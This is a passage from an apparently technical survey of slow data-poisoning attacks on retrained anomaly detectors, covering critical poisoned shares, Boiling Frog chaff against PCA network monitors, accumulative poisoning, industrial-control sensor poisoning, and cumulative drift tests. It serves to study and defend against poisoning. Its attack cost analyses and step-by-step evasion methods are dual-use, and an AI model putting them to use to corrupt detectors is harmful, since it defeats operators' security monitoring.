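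The formula can also be solved for the share. To reach a displacement of D on average, the attacker needs at least

ν = D/(1 + D),

the *critical poisoned share*. Put differently, the attacker has to send D poisoned points for every harmless one. A target 0.18 radii away takes 180 poisoned requests a day on a site with 1,000 harmless ones, and 180,000 on a site with a million.

The limit depends on the attacker's share of the data after selection. If a selection like the one in Herzog and colleagues' Android example raised that share from 1% to 10%, the limit would rise from 0.01 to 0.11 radii.

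### Retraining in batches

Few operators retrain after every point, but the limit is the same for batches. Suppose the operator replaces the whole window each month, and the attacker places a share ν of the new data one radius ahead of last month's centre. The new displacement is then ν(D + 1). Starting from 0, the monthly values are

ν, then ν + ν², then ν + ν² + ν³, and so on,

and this series adds up to ν/(1 − ν).

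An attacker with a 5% share can push the model 0.050 radii in the first month and 0.053 radii in the end. Attacking over many months therefore adds almost nothing to the distance when the share is small, although it may still help the attacker avoid detection. With a 50% share, it doubles the distance from 0.5 radii to 1.

An attacker gains from patience only because the accepted region moves with the centre. If the operator also required each point to lie within one radius of the original centre, the limit on displacement would fall from ν/(1 − ν) to ν radii. This would make almost no difference if the attacker supplied 5% of the data, but it would cap the displacement at one radius if the attacker supplied all of it, where there would otherwise be no cap. As is usual with a fixed reference, the detector would also reject harmless data that had drifted outside the original region.

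### When the detector starts to reject harmless data

So far we have assumed that the detector accepts every harmless point. In practice, as the accepted region moves towards the target, harmless points on the side away from the target fall outside it. The detector discards them, so they no longer pull the centre back, and the attacker's share of the remaining data rises.

A small example shows how much this can matter. Let the data have one feature, with harmless values spread evenly between −1 and 1, and let the radius be 1. At a displacement of D, the detector rejects a fraction D/2 of the harmless points. The remaining ones pull the centre back with an average strength, before dividing by n, of

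(1 − ν) · (D/2) · (1 − D/2).

This pull peaks at (1 − ν)/4 when D = 1, then weakens as D grows. If the poisoned share is above 20%, the push is always stronger than the pull, and the centre eventually moves completely outside the harmless data. Even a 5% share moves the centre 0.11 radii, twice the limit calculated above.

At that point, however, the detector is rejecting 5.6% of harmless inputs, which an operator could notice. Kloft and Laskov base a stop rule on this. If the false-positive rate rises above a cap α, the operator stops the updates and goes back to a safe earlier model.

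The rule restricts what the attacker gains from rejected data in two ways. The detector discards at most a fraction α of the harmless points, so the centre loses at most that fraction of the backward pull. Discarding points on the far side also moves the average of the others towards the target, but by no more than α radii. Adding both to the earlier equation gives

E(Dᵢ₊₁) − E(Dᵢ) ≤ [ν − (1 − ν) E(Dᵢ) + (1 − ν)(α E(Dᵢ) + α)] / n,

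and the right-hand side reaches zero at

(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α)).

When α = 0, this limit equals the old one. For a poisoned share of 5%, the new limit is 0.058 radii with a cap of 0.5% and 0.063 radii with a cap of 1%. A strict cap therefore restores nearly all of the protection that rejecting data would have removed.

The proof assumes that harmless data is symmetric around c₀ along the attack direction, so that going back to the old model does not itself help the attacker. The operator also has to know the false-positive rate, which can't be calculated from the alarms alone because someone must establish which rejected inputs were harmless. How to do that during normal operation and how strict to make the cap belong with the other retraining rules.

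### Twenty exploits against real web traffic

Kloft and Laskov tested the theory on web requests they recorded over ten days at a Fraunhofer research institute. They described each request by the three-byte sequences it contained. For targets they used 20 exploits from Metasploit, a toolkit security testers use to attack their own systems. The exploits and the detector are old, but these experiments from the early 2010s are still a direct check of the formulas.

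With the radius set so that 0.1% of harmless requests fell outside, the exploits were close to normal traffic, between 0.058 and 0.179 radii beyond the edge. These distances give critical shares from 5.5% to 15.2%, with fifteen of the exploits above 13%.

They then simulated attacks for the two extreme cases, using an average-out window.

| Target | Gap (radii) | Predicted critical share | Attack failed at | Attack succeeded at |
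|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALT-N WebAdmin exploit | 0.058 | 5.5% | 4.5% | 6% |
| IIS 5.0 WebDAV exploit | 0.179 | 15.2% | 14% | 16% |

The predictions come from the simpler formula, which ignores rejected harmless data. If the operator uses a stop rule with a cap of 0.5%, the full formula guarantees safety only up to shares of about 5.0% and 14.8%. Both failed attacks also used shares below those limits.

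A cap of 0.5% seems to have been realistic for this traffic. Kloft and Laskov ran the WebDAV attack with different shares of poisoned data, recorded the highest false-positive rate over 10,000 updates, and concluded that the cap would not disrupt normal operation. Harmless requests fell out of the region much more slowly than in the one-feature example above.

The same detector was easy to defeat when there was no limit on the attacker's share of the new data. In another experiment, the attacker supplied all the new data, and each new request replaced the most similar old one in a window of 250. The attacker had to replace between 2% and 35% of the window, depending on the exploit. The centre moved at about half the speed given by the average-out formula, partly because an attacker has to send real requests. Finding a string of bytes with exactly the desired features is generally hard, so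 the poisoned requests only approximated the best points.

### A harmless mean that moves

The limits assume that harmless data keeps the same mean, whereas operators retrain detectors because it doesn't. The equations show what changes. Suppose the harmless mean has moved m radii towards the target and then stays there, and the detector still accepts the harmless data. The push and pull now balance at

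D = m + ν/(1 − ν).

The attacker can still get only ν/(1 − ν) ahead of the harmless data, but nothing limits how far the harmless data will move. Suppose an exploit lies 0.15 radii outside the region and the attacker has a 5% share of the data. If the mean of the harmless data stays fixed, the attacker reaches 0.053 radii on average and fails. If a website redesign moves ordinary requests 0.10 radii towards the exploit, the same attacker gets through. The attacker does not have to cause the drift, and one with several exploits can choose the one the traffic is moving towards.

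So the theorem limits the movement the attacker adds, but the operator sees only the total movement. Natural drift can also trigger the stop rule when there is no attack, by pushing harmless inputs out of the region. The rule then brings back an older model that fits the new data even less well.

The web experiments could not reveal this problem because Kloft and Laskov drew the harmless requests at random from a fixed pool, which removed any change over the ten days. The close match between prediction and result therefore supports the formulas only for stable traffic.

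### Poisoned points that form a clump

The best attack places every point at the edge of the accepted region in the same direction. Each point passes the detector's check, but together they may be conspicuous, and Kloft and Laskov's model has no test for this.

Suppose 5% of a batch of 1,000 points is poisoned, and all 50 poisoned points lie at the greatest distance from the centre that the detector accepts. The usual batch tests miss them even when the operator tests each point's distance from the centre. The KS statistic rises by about 0.05, below the alarm threshold of 0.081 from the earlier example, and PSI with ten equal groups is about 0.02, below its threshold of 0.051.

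A test of only the edge does far better. If 99% of harmless points normally lie within a given distance, about 10 points in a clean batch should lie beyond it. The poisoned batch has about 60, too many to be chance.

The attacker can avoid this by spreading the points out or moving them inwards, but then each point pushes the model less. If the average push falls to half a radius, the limit also halves, to ½ · ν/(1 − ν), and the critical share for the WebDAV exploit rises from 15% to 26%. A batch test can therefore make a slow attack harder even if it never raises an alarm, as long as it checks the region where the attacker's points would push the model most.

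### What is known about other models

Part of the argument also applies to any model trained until the pulls of its training examples cancel out. Each example pulls the model's parameters in the direction that would reduce the error on it. The gradient of the loss, the function that measures this error, determines the strength and direction of the pull.

Suppose the attacker wants the model to settle at parameters w. Let g be the strength of the clean data's average pull at w, and let G be the strongest pull that one poisoned example can exert there. The poison has to cancel the clean data, so

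(1 − ν) g ≤ ν G, which means ν ≥ g/(G + g).

For the centre-and-radius detector, g is D and G is 1, so the formula again becomes D/(1 + D). If nothing limits the pull of a single example, G has no upper bound and the formula guarantees no protection.

*Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) works out exactly which shares of poisoned data allow an attacker to reach given parameters, and derives a threshold that is easy to compute. An operator usually cares about a particular input rather than particular parameters, so *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) first looks for parameters that would misclassify the input, without poisoning anything, and then uses the threshold to calculate the share needed to reach them. The result is useful for ranking targets from easy to hard, but less safe as a guarantee, because other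 parameters may misclassify the same input and take less poison to reach.

An attacker who watches the model and adapts after every update needs a different kind of proof. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, provide one for attackers with a fixed share of the stream. Let θ be the current model and θ′ the next one. The defender chooses a function λ that gives every possible model a number, and looks for a constant C such that

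E[λ(θ′)] − λ(θ) + harm(θ) ≤ C

for every model and every point the attacker may send. In the long run the increases and decreases of λ average out to zero, so the average harm cannot exceed C.

For the simple case of the centre-and-radius detector, we take the displacement D as the harm and set λ = nD/(1 − ν). The expected increase in λ is at most ν/(1 − ν) − D. Adding D to this bound gives C = ν/(1 − ν), the same limit as before.

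Bose and colleagues use a computer to search for a good λ for estimating a mean and for linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a flat boundary. They tested the classifiers on three image datasets, with 1% to 5% of the data poisoned. Every attack they tried did less harm than the certified limit, so the harm from the worst possible attack lies between the most harm they observed and that limit. The method can also help a defender choose the learning rate and other settings. Like Kloft and Laskov, they assume that the harmless data has a fixed distribution, and they leave deep neural networks to future work.

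For larger models, some methods calculate bounds step by step. At each training step, one such method, *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025), computes a range that must contain every parameter value the poison could have produced. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) points out that these ranges can widen until the final bound is useless, and instead writes the whole training process as one optimisation problem. Solving that problem completely yields both the strongest possible attack and an exact guarantee, but the looser ranges are easier to compute for large models.

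Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied models that learn from a sequence of datasets while a penalty keeps each new version close to the last. They proved that no choice of penalty can guarantee that the model converges to the right answer when the attacker poisons a constant fraction of the datasets and shifts the data each time, even by a limited amount, as in frog-boiling. The shifts look like legitimate changes, so a penalty strong enough to block them also blocks real learning.

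The result is consistent with the limits above. A detector whose centre stays 0.053 radii from where it should be has failed to converge, but the damage is small and has a known maximum. Hu and Duan rule out full recovery under a steady attack, which is a weaker claim than that the attacker can push the model anywhere.

They also show that a defence can limit the damage to linear models when the attacker poisons only a fixed number K of the T datasets. The defence compares consecutive updates and discards the last two when they disagree too much. The bound on the remaining error is proportional to K²/T, so it shrinks as T grows. If the attacker poisons a constant fraction of the datasets, K grows with T, and so does the bound.

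## What a slow attack costs compared with a single large one

An attacker with a small share of the training data gains little reach by attacking slowly, as the monthly example in the last section showed. Many would still do so, because spreading poison over many rounds puts less into any single batch, though it usually takes more in total. This helps the attacker if the operator compares each batch only with recent ones, but the attacker needs even more poison if the model soon forgets old data.

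It helps to keep four costs apart:

- *Amount* is all the data the attacker has to produce and deliver.
- *Peak visibility* is how unusual the most suspicious batch looks.
- *Time* matters because the operator may discover the attack for unrelated reasons, or change the detector, before the attack is finished.
- *Upkeep* is the poison needed just to hold the ground already gained, since clean data pulls the model back and old poison ages out.

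### Why several batches can do what one cannot

As with the centre-and-radius detector, each batch that the current model accepts can widen the range of readings accepted in the next. Suppose a monitor on a water tank has learned levels up to 80 centimetres and rejects any reading more than 10 centimetres above the highest level it has learned. A false reading of 120 never gets into the training data, however often the attacker sends it, but a false reading of 90 does. If the monitor is retrained after each round, the attacker can then send 100 in the second round, 110 in the third and 120 in the fourth.

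In a slow attack, an attacker who can observe or imitate the current model can also adjust the next batch if a retraining moved the model less than expected, whereas with a single batch the attacker has to get everything right in advance.

Both advantages appear when the attack is written as a control problem, the task of steering a system by a series of actions at the lowest cost. The state is the model θₜ, the action is the injected data aₜ, and hₜ is the honest data that arrives in the same round. Retraining is a function F that produces the next model:

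θₜ₊₁ = F(θₜ, hₜ, aₜ), where aₜ must belong to S(θₜ).

S(θₜ) is the set of batches that pass the checks while θₜ is in use. The attacker wants to end near a target model θ* without spending too much, and so minimises

Σₜ c(aₜ) + w ‖θ_T − θ*‖²,

where c is the cost of each action and w is the weight the attacker gives to missing the target. If the operator retrains on a window, the state also includes the data stored in it. A one-shot attacker can choose only from S(θ₀), whereas a patient one gets a new set of options every round.

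A small example shows how the costs trade off. Let D be the displacement the attacker wants after T rounds. Suppose each retraining keeps a fraction ρ of the displacement so far and adds the attacker's latest push uₜ:

Dₜ = ρ Dₜ₋₁ + uₜ.

A model that moves a tenth of the way towards each new batch has ρ = 0.9. If only the total amount mattered and ρ were below 1, the cheapest plan would be one big push in the last round, because earlier pushes fade. But for bell-shaped data, the evidence that a batch's mean has shifted grows with the square of the shift, so an attacker who worries about detection would rather minimise the sum of the squares. The best plan is then

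uₜ = D ρᵀ⁻ᵗ / (1 + ρ² + ρ⁴ + … + ρ²⁽ᵀ⁻¹⁾),

in which the pushes grow gradually and the last is the largest. The table gives the largest push and the total of all pushes, both as multiples of D.

| Rounds | ρ = 1: largest, total | ρ = 0.9: largest, total | ρ = 0.5: largest, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.33, 1.00 | 0.41, 1.10 | 0.76, 1.33 |
| 10 | 0.10, 1.00 | 0.22, 1.41 | 0.75, 1.50 |
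| 30 | 0.03, 1.00 | 0.19, 1.82 | 0.75, 1.50 |

If the model forgets nothing, a slow attack takes more time but no more poison. If the model keeps 90% each round, spreading the attack over ten rounds cuts the largest push by almost four fifths but takes 41% more poison, and another twenty rounds help very little. If it keeps half, the attacker needs 50% more poison to make the largest push only a quarter smaller. In the monthly example with a 5% poisoned share, ρ was only 0.05, so going slowly achieved little.

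The table sets no limit on how hard the attacker can push. Suppose instead that the checks reject any push above m. A single batch can then move the model by at most m, while repeated pushes of m can move it by up to m/(1 − ρ), or 10m if ρ is 0.9. In that case, an attacker who needs a displacement of 5m can achieve it only with the slow attack, so there is no single-batch attack to compare it with.

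### The Boiling Frog attack on network traffic

The best-known measurements of this trade-off come from 2008 and 2009 studies of a detector that monitored a backbone network for denial-of-service attacks, in which someone floods a victim with traffic. The detector used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data varies most.

The detector recorded the traffic on every link every five minutes. Let y be one set of readings, μ their usual mean, and V a matrix whose columns are the four directions of greatest variation. The detector treated movement along those directions as normal and raised an alarm if the rest was too large:

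‖(I − VVᵀ)(y − μ)‖² > Q.

A flood of size δ adds traffic to every link on its route. If the vector a describes that route, the flood adds δ(I − VVᵀ)a to the part of the traffic that the normal directions (the columns of V) don't explain. The attacker therefore wants a to lie close to the normal directions, and can move them towards it by sending useless traffic, called chaff, along the same route while the detector is collecting training data. The chaff makes traffic on the route vary more, so PCA tilts its normal directions towards a, and a later flood on that route stands out less.

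Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, tested poisoning on recorded traffic from Abilene, a research backbone with twelve access points. Their attacker controlled one access point and could see only the traffic there. It added the most chaff (junk traffic) when traffic was already high, which increases the variance more than a steady stream would. In the one-week attack, the detector was trained on the poisoned week and tested on simulated floods the following week. Without chaff, it missed 4% of the floods. Chaff that raised average traffic on the targeted route by 4% doubled the miss rate, and a 10% increase in traffic raised it to 24%.

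*ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009), a later and fuller study, found that the same kind of attacker, using the same 10% of chaff, made the detector miss 28% of floods. An attacker who knew the traffic on every link, including future traffic, raised that to 38%. To hide half the floods with a single week of poisoning, the more realistic attacker had to raise traffic by about 18%.

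The slow version, called Boiling Frog, used the detector's weekly retraining. Each week the detector discarded the moments it had flagged and trained from scratch on the rest. The attacker raised average traffic on the poisoned links by a fixed percentage each week. At 5% growth a week, the miss rate rose from 3.67% to 50% in three weeks, and at 15% it passed 70% in the same time. Growth of 1% or 2% a week also raised the miss rate dramatically, but took longer.

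On the three slower schedules, the detector rejected about 5% of the chaff each week, so the attacker wasted only that share of the effort. On the 15% schedule, the detector rejected a larger share at first, but the rate fell to about 5% after a month. By then it had trained on enough chaff to accept more of it, which is an example of S(θ) widening.

*Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors*, an abstract from the same project, described the slow attack as greatly reducing the volume of chaff for a moderate increase in duration. That is true of the chaff added in any one week, but not of the total. Growth of 5% a week compounds to 5%, 10.3% and 15.8% above normal in the three weeks, which adds up to 31% of a normal week's traffic, compared with 18% for the single-week attack. At 1% a week, an attacker would need fifteen weeks to reach about the same level, and the chaff would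 add up to 126% of a normal week's traffic.

The highest week also fell only slightly, from 18% to 15.8%, but the change from one week to the next fell from 18% to 5%. The slow attack therefore defeats an operator who compares each week with the last, but an operator with a fixed reference from before the attack would see nearly as large a rise as from a single large attack.

The total is high because this detector was retrained each week without any of the old data, including the chaff. Only its tolerance for chaff carried over, so the attacker had to supply the full amount again each week, plus a little more.

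The comparison between 18% and 5% also mixes two kinds of data. The single-week figure comes from real traffic, while the multi-week figures come from simulated traffic with the same daily and weekly rhythm throughout. Rubinstein and colleagues had six months of real recordings but found that the traffic changed too much for the PCA detector to work consistently from week to week. They argued that steady traffic was the easy case for the detector, so failure there was strong evidence against it. That argument is fair as a criticism of the detector, but it is less informative about how much chaff an attacker would need on a real network, where natural drift might hide the chaff one week and cancel its effect the next.

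### A build-up that barely changes accuracy

In the PCA attack, the detector's misses increased with the amount of poison, so an operator who regularly tested it with simulated floods could have caught the poisoning halfway through. In 2021, Pang, Yang and colleagues showed in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* that an attacker can postpone almost all the visible damage until the end.

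Their attack works on models that learn continuously, with each batch adjusting the parameters left by the previous one. Let L be the error on a test set, g its gradient at the current parameters, and b the gradient of the error on the next training batch. With a learning rate of β, training on that batch changes the test error by approximately

−β (g · b).

Normally g and b point in similar directions, so the product is positive and the test error falls. The attacker uses a long run of batches to move the model to a point where the product is strongly negative but the test error is still almost normal. Training on the next ordinary batch then sharply raises the test error.

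Pang and colleagues tried this on a network that sorted small photographs into ten classes. A single poisoned batch lowered accuracy from 83.4% to 72.1%. After a 1,000-step build-up, accuracy was still 82.1%, but a single batch of clean data then cut it to 27.7%.

They also limited how much one update could change the model. With a limit ten times tighter than in that comparison, the single poisoned batch had almost no effect, leaving accuracy at 83.1%, but the model that had gone through the build-up still fell to 69.5%. Tightening the limit another tenfold kept the loss in accuracy to a few points, though tight limits also slow learning from legitimate data. So a limit that completely stops a one-shot attack may be too weak to stop one that follows a build-up.

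The attacker in those tests had unusual powers. They took part in federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model, so they could submit harmful updates directly. When the attacker could only alter training images slightly, the effect was smaller. A poisoned batch alone lowered accuracy by 2.5 points, and the same attack after a build-up lowered it by 8.9. The build-up itself had already lowered accuracy from 83.4% to 80.0%, which a careful operator might notice.

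An attacker would rarely want a malware scanner to collapse, because the operator would restore the previous version. The attack also requires detailed knowledge of the model's current parameters and depends on the order of the updates. If the operator trains each version from scratch on shuffled data, no parameters carry over from the build-up. The narrower lesson for continuously updated detectors is that a normal test score does not guarantee that the next retraining is safe.

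### Industrial control, where the evidence changed

Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, tested slow poisoning on detectors for industrial plants and found at first that it hardly worked. The detectors were autoencoders, neural networks that compress a set of sensor readings and then try to rebuild it. An autoencoder rebuilds familiar patterns well, so a large error indicates something abnormal. The detectors retrained on new readings, but only those that had not raised an alarm.

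The attacker controlled a sensor and knew everything about the detector. They wanted to send a false reading with physical consequences, such as reporting a low level for a full tank so that the pumps would keep filling it. First, they had to train the detector to accept the reading.

One of the two methods worked like the water-tank example. The attacker tried a pattern halfway between normal readings and the final attack. If it raised an alarm, the attacker took a smaller step. If it passed, the detector trained on it, and the attacker next tried a pattern halfway between that one and the final attack. The other method calculated which poison would most reduce the detector's error on the final attack. Sometimes the poisoned detector began to raise alarms on normal readings, and the attacker had to add clean data to stop them, which was not necessary in the PCA experiments.

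On artificial signals, a moderate change required more poisoned samples than there were training samples, and the number required grew almost in proportion to the size of the training set. Kravchik and Shabtai then tested ten recorded attacks on SWaT, a small water-treatment plant built for research. They could not hide any of the ten at full strength. They could hide four after weakening them, but one of those needed no poison because its error was already below the alarm threshold. When the detector monitored two more related sensors, they could no longer hide the other three.

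A year later the group reported the opposite for most of the SWaT attacks it tried. In *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021) recreated seven SWaT attacks and tested each on four detectors that processed 2 to 30 readings at a time. The halfway method succeeded in 25 of the 28 combinations, using 1 to 39 poisoned samples.

The recordings used in 2020 contained the false readings but not the true ones they replaced, so the attacker had no clean data to start from. In 2021 the researchers applied the same manipulations to clean recordings and also kept the attacks within a range that the network could reproduce. They did not test which change mattered. The 2020 result may therefore be due more to the limits the experiment placed on the attacker than to the strength of autoencoders.

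Even so, the later work found that slow poisoning could require many samples. On artificial signals, the largest changes took between 12 and 85 poisoned samples when the training set was only as long as ten of them. With unlimited time, the attacker could reach almost any target, but Kravchik and colleagues considered this impractical because ordinary changes in the plant would undo the poison and a human operator would have longer to notice.

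Their experiments leave out most of that upkeep. After each step, the detector retrained on the new poison and some of its original data, with no new clean readings unless the attacker chose to add them. In a real plant, clean readings would arrive between the poisoned ones and partly undo their effect, so an attacker would probably need more poisoned samples than in the experiments.

The defender can also make the attacker use more poisoned samples. When two detectors with different time spans monitored the same artificial signals, the attacker had to satisfy both. For one target, the attacker needed 5 or 8 poisoned samples, depending on the detector, when only one was used, and 62 when both were. For a slightly smaller target, the attacker needed 3 or 5 samples for one detector and 12 for both. Lowering the alarm threshold had a similar effect, but if the operator lowers it too far, normal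 readings set off alarms.

### When the plant reacts to the poison

A real plant responds to an attack, unlike recorded data. If a sensor reports a false flow, the controllers adjust valves, which changes other readings that the detector also receives. In *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) tested how this affects the effort an attack takes, using a standard simulation of a chemical plant with 41 measurements. The attacker falsified one sensor and tried to make the plant shut itself down.

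All four attacks succeeded, with between 4 and 11 poisoned samples. The detector raised between 73 and 349 alerts per attack without poisoning, but none in three of the four cases with poisoning. In the fourth case it raised 71 alerts, after the false readings had ended and just before the shutdown, which was too late to be useful.

The attacks used few poisoned samples, but most of the work came before the first one. The researchers had to search extensively for attacks that worked. For each attack, they then trained one model to predict how the rest of the plant would react to a false reading and another to predict whether the plant would shut down. The shutdown models needed between 518 and 19,537 simulated trials. Each poisoned sample also had to include quiet periods for the plant to recover, because the poison made the plant more fragile and could shut it down too early.

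The same study measured how well the poison works when the attacker's copy of the detector differs from the real one. When the real detector used the same network but a different training method, poison that fooled the attacker's copy in 16 settings also fooled the real detector in 13 of them with one method and 9 with another. (The paper's text gives lower percentages because it counts the 16 settings twice.) When the real detector was a different kind of neural network, the poison failed in all 70 settings. It reduced that detector's error on the final attack by a similar amount, but not enough to avoid an alarm.

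In these transfer tests, the attacker prepared the poison in advance and the real detector trained on it all at once. The attacker had no feedback from the real detector to show that more poison was needed. With some feedback, they might have kept adding it until the error was low enough.

### When going slowly pays

An attacker gains the most from going slowly when the operator's checks adapt to recent data and the model keeps what it has learned. Both conditions hold for a continuously updated detector that filters new data with its current version. They also hold for a detector with a long training window, as long as the attack is shorter than the window.

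With a short training window, the attacker has to add new poison at every retraining just to keep the shift already made. Slow poisoning then makes sense only if the checks would reject a large batch, as in the PCA case, and the attacker can afford the extra data. Chaff costs little for someone who already controls a router. Working programs that pass for harmless, or customer accounts with a believable history, cost much more, so an attacker who pays for each one has good reason to make a single large attack.

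Long attacks also carry a cost for every round, whatever the attacker sends. Suppose the model forgets nothing. The visibility cost of reaching a displacement D is then kD²/T for some constant k, and if each round costs f, the total is

kD²/T + fT.

The total cost is smallest when T = D√(k/f). A longer attack raises the total, and quadrupling f, the cost of a round, halves the best length. Much of f is the risk of discovery by other means, such as an analyst who happens to look at the right file. If that risk is 1% a week, an attack has an 86% chance of escaping such discovery for fifteen weeks and a 59% chance of escaping it for a year.

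A deadline can matter more to an attacker than any of these drawbacks. An exploit loses its value when the vendor fixes the flaw it uses, and poison calculated for one detector may be useless once the operator switches to another kind.

An operator can measure how fast their detector forgets by copying the detector and the recent data, adding a known, harmless shift to one batch, and retraining the copy on the usual schedule. The part of the shift that remains after each round is the ρ of the example above. If the detector trains from scratch on a fixed window, the effect will probably stay fairly steady and then vanish when the batch drops out of the window. From that date, the operator can work out how long an attacker can keep building on a single batch of poison.

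## Choosing a test that adds up evidence over time

A slow attack has to keep moving the data in one direction. A *cumulative test* uses this by adding up evidence across batches and raising an alarm when the total is large enough. If the honest data is stable, it can stop an attack like the fifty-batch example after about five batches. The attacker can get further when the honest data drifts, because the test takes longer to distinguish a steady push from a run of natural changes.

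### CUSUM and Page-Hinkley

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, dates from 1954 and stores a single number, S, which starts at 0. Let xₜ be some measurement of batch t, such as the mean of a feature, and let μ₀ be its normal value. After each batch the operator computes

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ₀ − k)

and raises an alarm if Sₜ passes a line H. The allowance k absorbs small deviations. The maximum keeps S from going below 0, so a long quiet period can't offset a later attack.

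In the fifty-batch example, each batch mean had a standard error of 0.032 and the attacker raised the mean by 0.02 per batch. Suppose the operator knows from a long clean record that the normal mean is 0, and sets k = 0.016 and H = 0.16, which gives about 1,000 batches between false alarms. Without noise, S takes the values 0.004, 0.028, 0.072, 0.136 and 0.220, so the alarm comes at the fifth batch, when the mean has moved by 0.10. Comparing neighbouring batches had roughly a three in four chance of missing the attack over all fifty batches.

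This sum detects only increases, so the operator needs a second sum with the signs reversed to detect decreases. The last batch at which S was 0 is an estimate of when the change began.

The Page-Hinkley test stores a running total U without the maximum, together with the lowest value U has had. In its common form it computes

Uₜ = Uₜ₋₁ + xₜ − x̄ₜ − k

and raises an alarm when Uₜ is more than H above its lowest value. If x̄ₜ were the fixed value μ₀, the two tests would give identical results, because subtracting the lowest total has the same effect as restarting at 0.

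Usually, though, x̄ₜ is the average of all data so far, including the poisoned batches. After a long clean history, those batches move the average slowly, so including them does little harm. But Korycki and Krawczyk describe a version that averages over a window of older data, and that average shifts with the poisoned data. Like the twelve-batch rolling reference earlier, a twelve-batch average trails a rise of 0.02 per batch by only 0.13, so the total never builds up if the allowance is larger than that.

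CUSUM and Page-Hinkley need labels only if the measurement itself does, as an error rate does.

### ADWIN

Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, introduced ADWIN for operators who don't want to guess how fast the data will change. It stores a window of recent values between 0 and 1, in compressed form, and considers many ways to cut the window into an older part with n₀ values and a newer part with n₁. It signals drift if, for any cut, the two averages differ by more than

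ε = √[½ (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) ln(4n/δ)],

where n is the length of the whole window and δ sets the tolerance for false alarms. ADWIN then drops the oldest data until no cut exceeds the line. The values can be labelled errors or something that needs no labels, such as the detector's scores.

Under a slow, steady shift, ADWIN's window keeps growing until its older and newer parts differ enough to trigger an alarm. Suppose a detector has an error rate of 5% over 10,000 labelled items, and the rate then rises by one percentage point per 1,000 items. With δ = 0.002, and ignoring noise, ADWIN raises the alarm after about 7,800 more items, when the error rate is nearly 13%. A tighter threshold that uses the observed variance reduces this to about 5,000 items.

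Bifet and Gavaldà proved bounds on ADWIN's false positives and false negatives. After an alarm, ADWIN discards the older data on the assumption that the newer data is correct. This is risky during a poisoning attack, because the older data is the clean part. An operator can keep a separate copy of the old data and use ADWIN only as an alarm.

### Tests on the error rate: DDM and EDDM

The Drift Detection Method (DDM) requires a correct label for every item it checks. Sethi and Kantardzic (2017), in *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data*, set out its rules. After i items, DDM has the error rate so far, pᵢ, and its standard error, sᵢ = √[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/i]. It remembers the values p_min and s_min from the moment when pᵢ + sᵢ was lowest. It issues a warning when

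pᵢ + sᵢ ≥ p_min + 2 s_min

and signals drift when the 2 becomes a 3.

Sethi and Kantardzic report that DDM failed on slow drifts. Other researchers developed the Early Drift Detection Method (EDDM) for these drifts. Like DDM, EDDM needs labels, but it measures the number of items between consecutive errors. It stores the mean and standard deviation of these distances, and the highest value so far of the mean plus two standard deviations. With the usual settings, it warns when this sum falls below 95% of its peak and signals drift when it falls below 90%.

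In the example with the rising error rate, EDDM is faster than DDM when the rise begins early. If it begins after 1,000 items, EDDM signals drift about 1,700 items later and DDM about 3,700 items later. If it begins after 10,000 items, EDDM takes about 3,900 items and DDM about 3,500. This is because EDDM always reacts to a drop of a tenth, while DDM's threshold tightens as data accumulates. EDDM is also prone to false alarms early on, because 1,000 items contain only about 50 errors, and with so few, chance alone shifts the average distance between them by about 14%.

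Both tests average over all items since the start, which dilutes a recent rise. After 100,000 clean items, DDM would need about 5,400 items to signal the same drift, more than it would need after 10,000.

Resetting the test at every retraining is worse. If the operator retrains every 1,000 items and restarts DDM each time, the average error rate rises by only half a point within each round, but DDM needs a rise of about 1.4 points to raise an alarm. The attack can then continue indefinitely with little risk of one. Any cumulative test loses its evidence this way if its memory is part of the model that the operator replaces.

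An error rate also can't reveal an attack that leaves it unchanged, such as the build-up that Pang and colleagues demonstrated. If the labels come from the poisoned stream, the new model's predictions may even match them more and more often.

### How far an attack gets before the alarm

When unpoisoned data drifts, μ₀ goes out of date and the CUSUM described above keeps raising false alarms. The operator can instead add up the round-to-round changes in a quantity mₜ, such as the average score that the model from round t gives to a fixed set of malware. Let Xₜ = mₜ − mₜ₋₁.

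Suppose natural drift is a random walk, so that each Xₜ is an independent normal draw with mean 0 and variance q. An attacker adds v to every change. Ignore sampling noise, which mostly cancels when successive changes are added together. The evidence for an attack in one batch is the log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how much more probable Xₜ is with the attack than without it:

ℓₜ = (v/q)(Xₜ − v/2).

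CUSUM adds these up as Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + ℓₜ) and raises an alarm when the sum reaches h. ℓₜ averages −v²/(2q) without an attack and +v²/(2q) during one. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) explains that, in general, the average after a change is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how different the new distribution is from the old one.

So during an attack the sum reaches h after about 2qh/v² batches. Without an attack it has to climb against its own trend, and the chance that it does so before falling back to 0 shrinks like e⁻ʰ. The average time between false alarms therefore grows like eʰ, and h = ln A is enough for a false-alarm interval of at least A. This gives

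delay ≈ 2q ln(A)/v² and displacement ≈ 2q ln(A)/v.

Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that no test can have a shorter worst-case delay than this when A is large, and that CUSUM with a line at ln A achieves it (reviewed in *Beyond boundaries*, 2024). George Moustakides later showed that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's criterion (recounted in Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, 2026). Both results assume that the operator knows the speed v.

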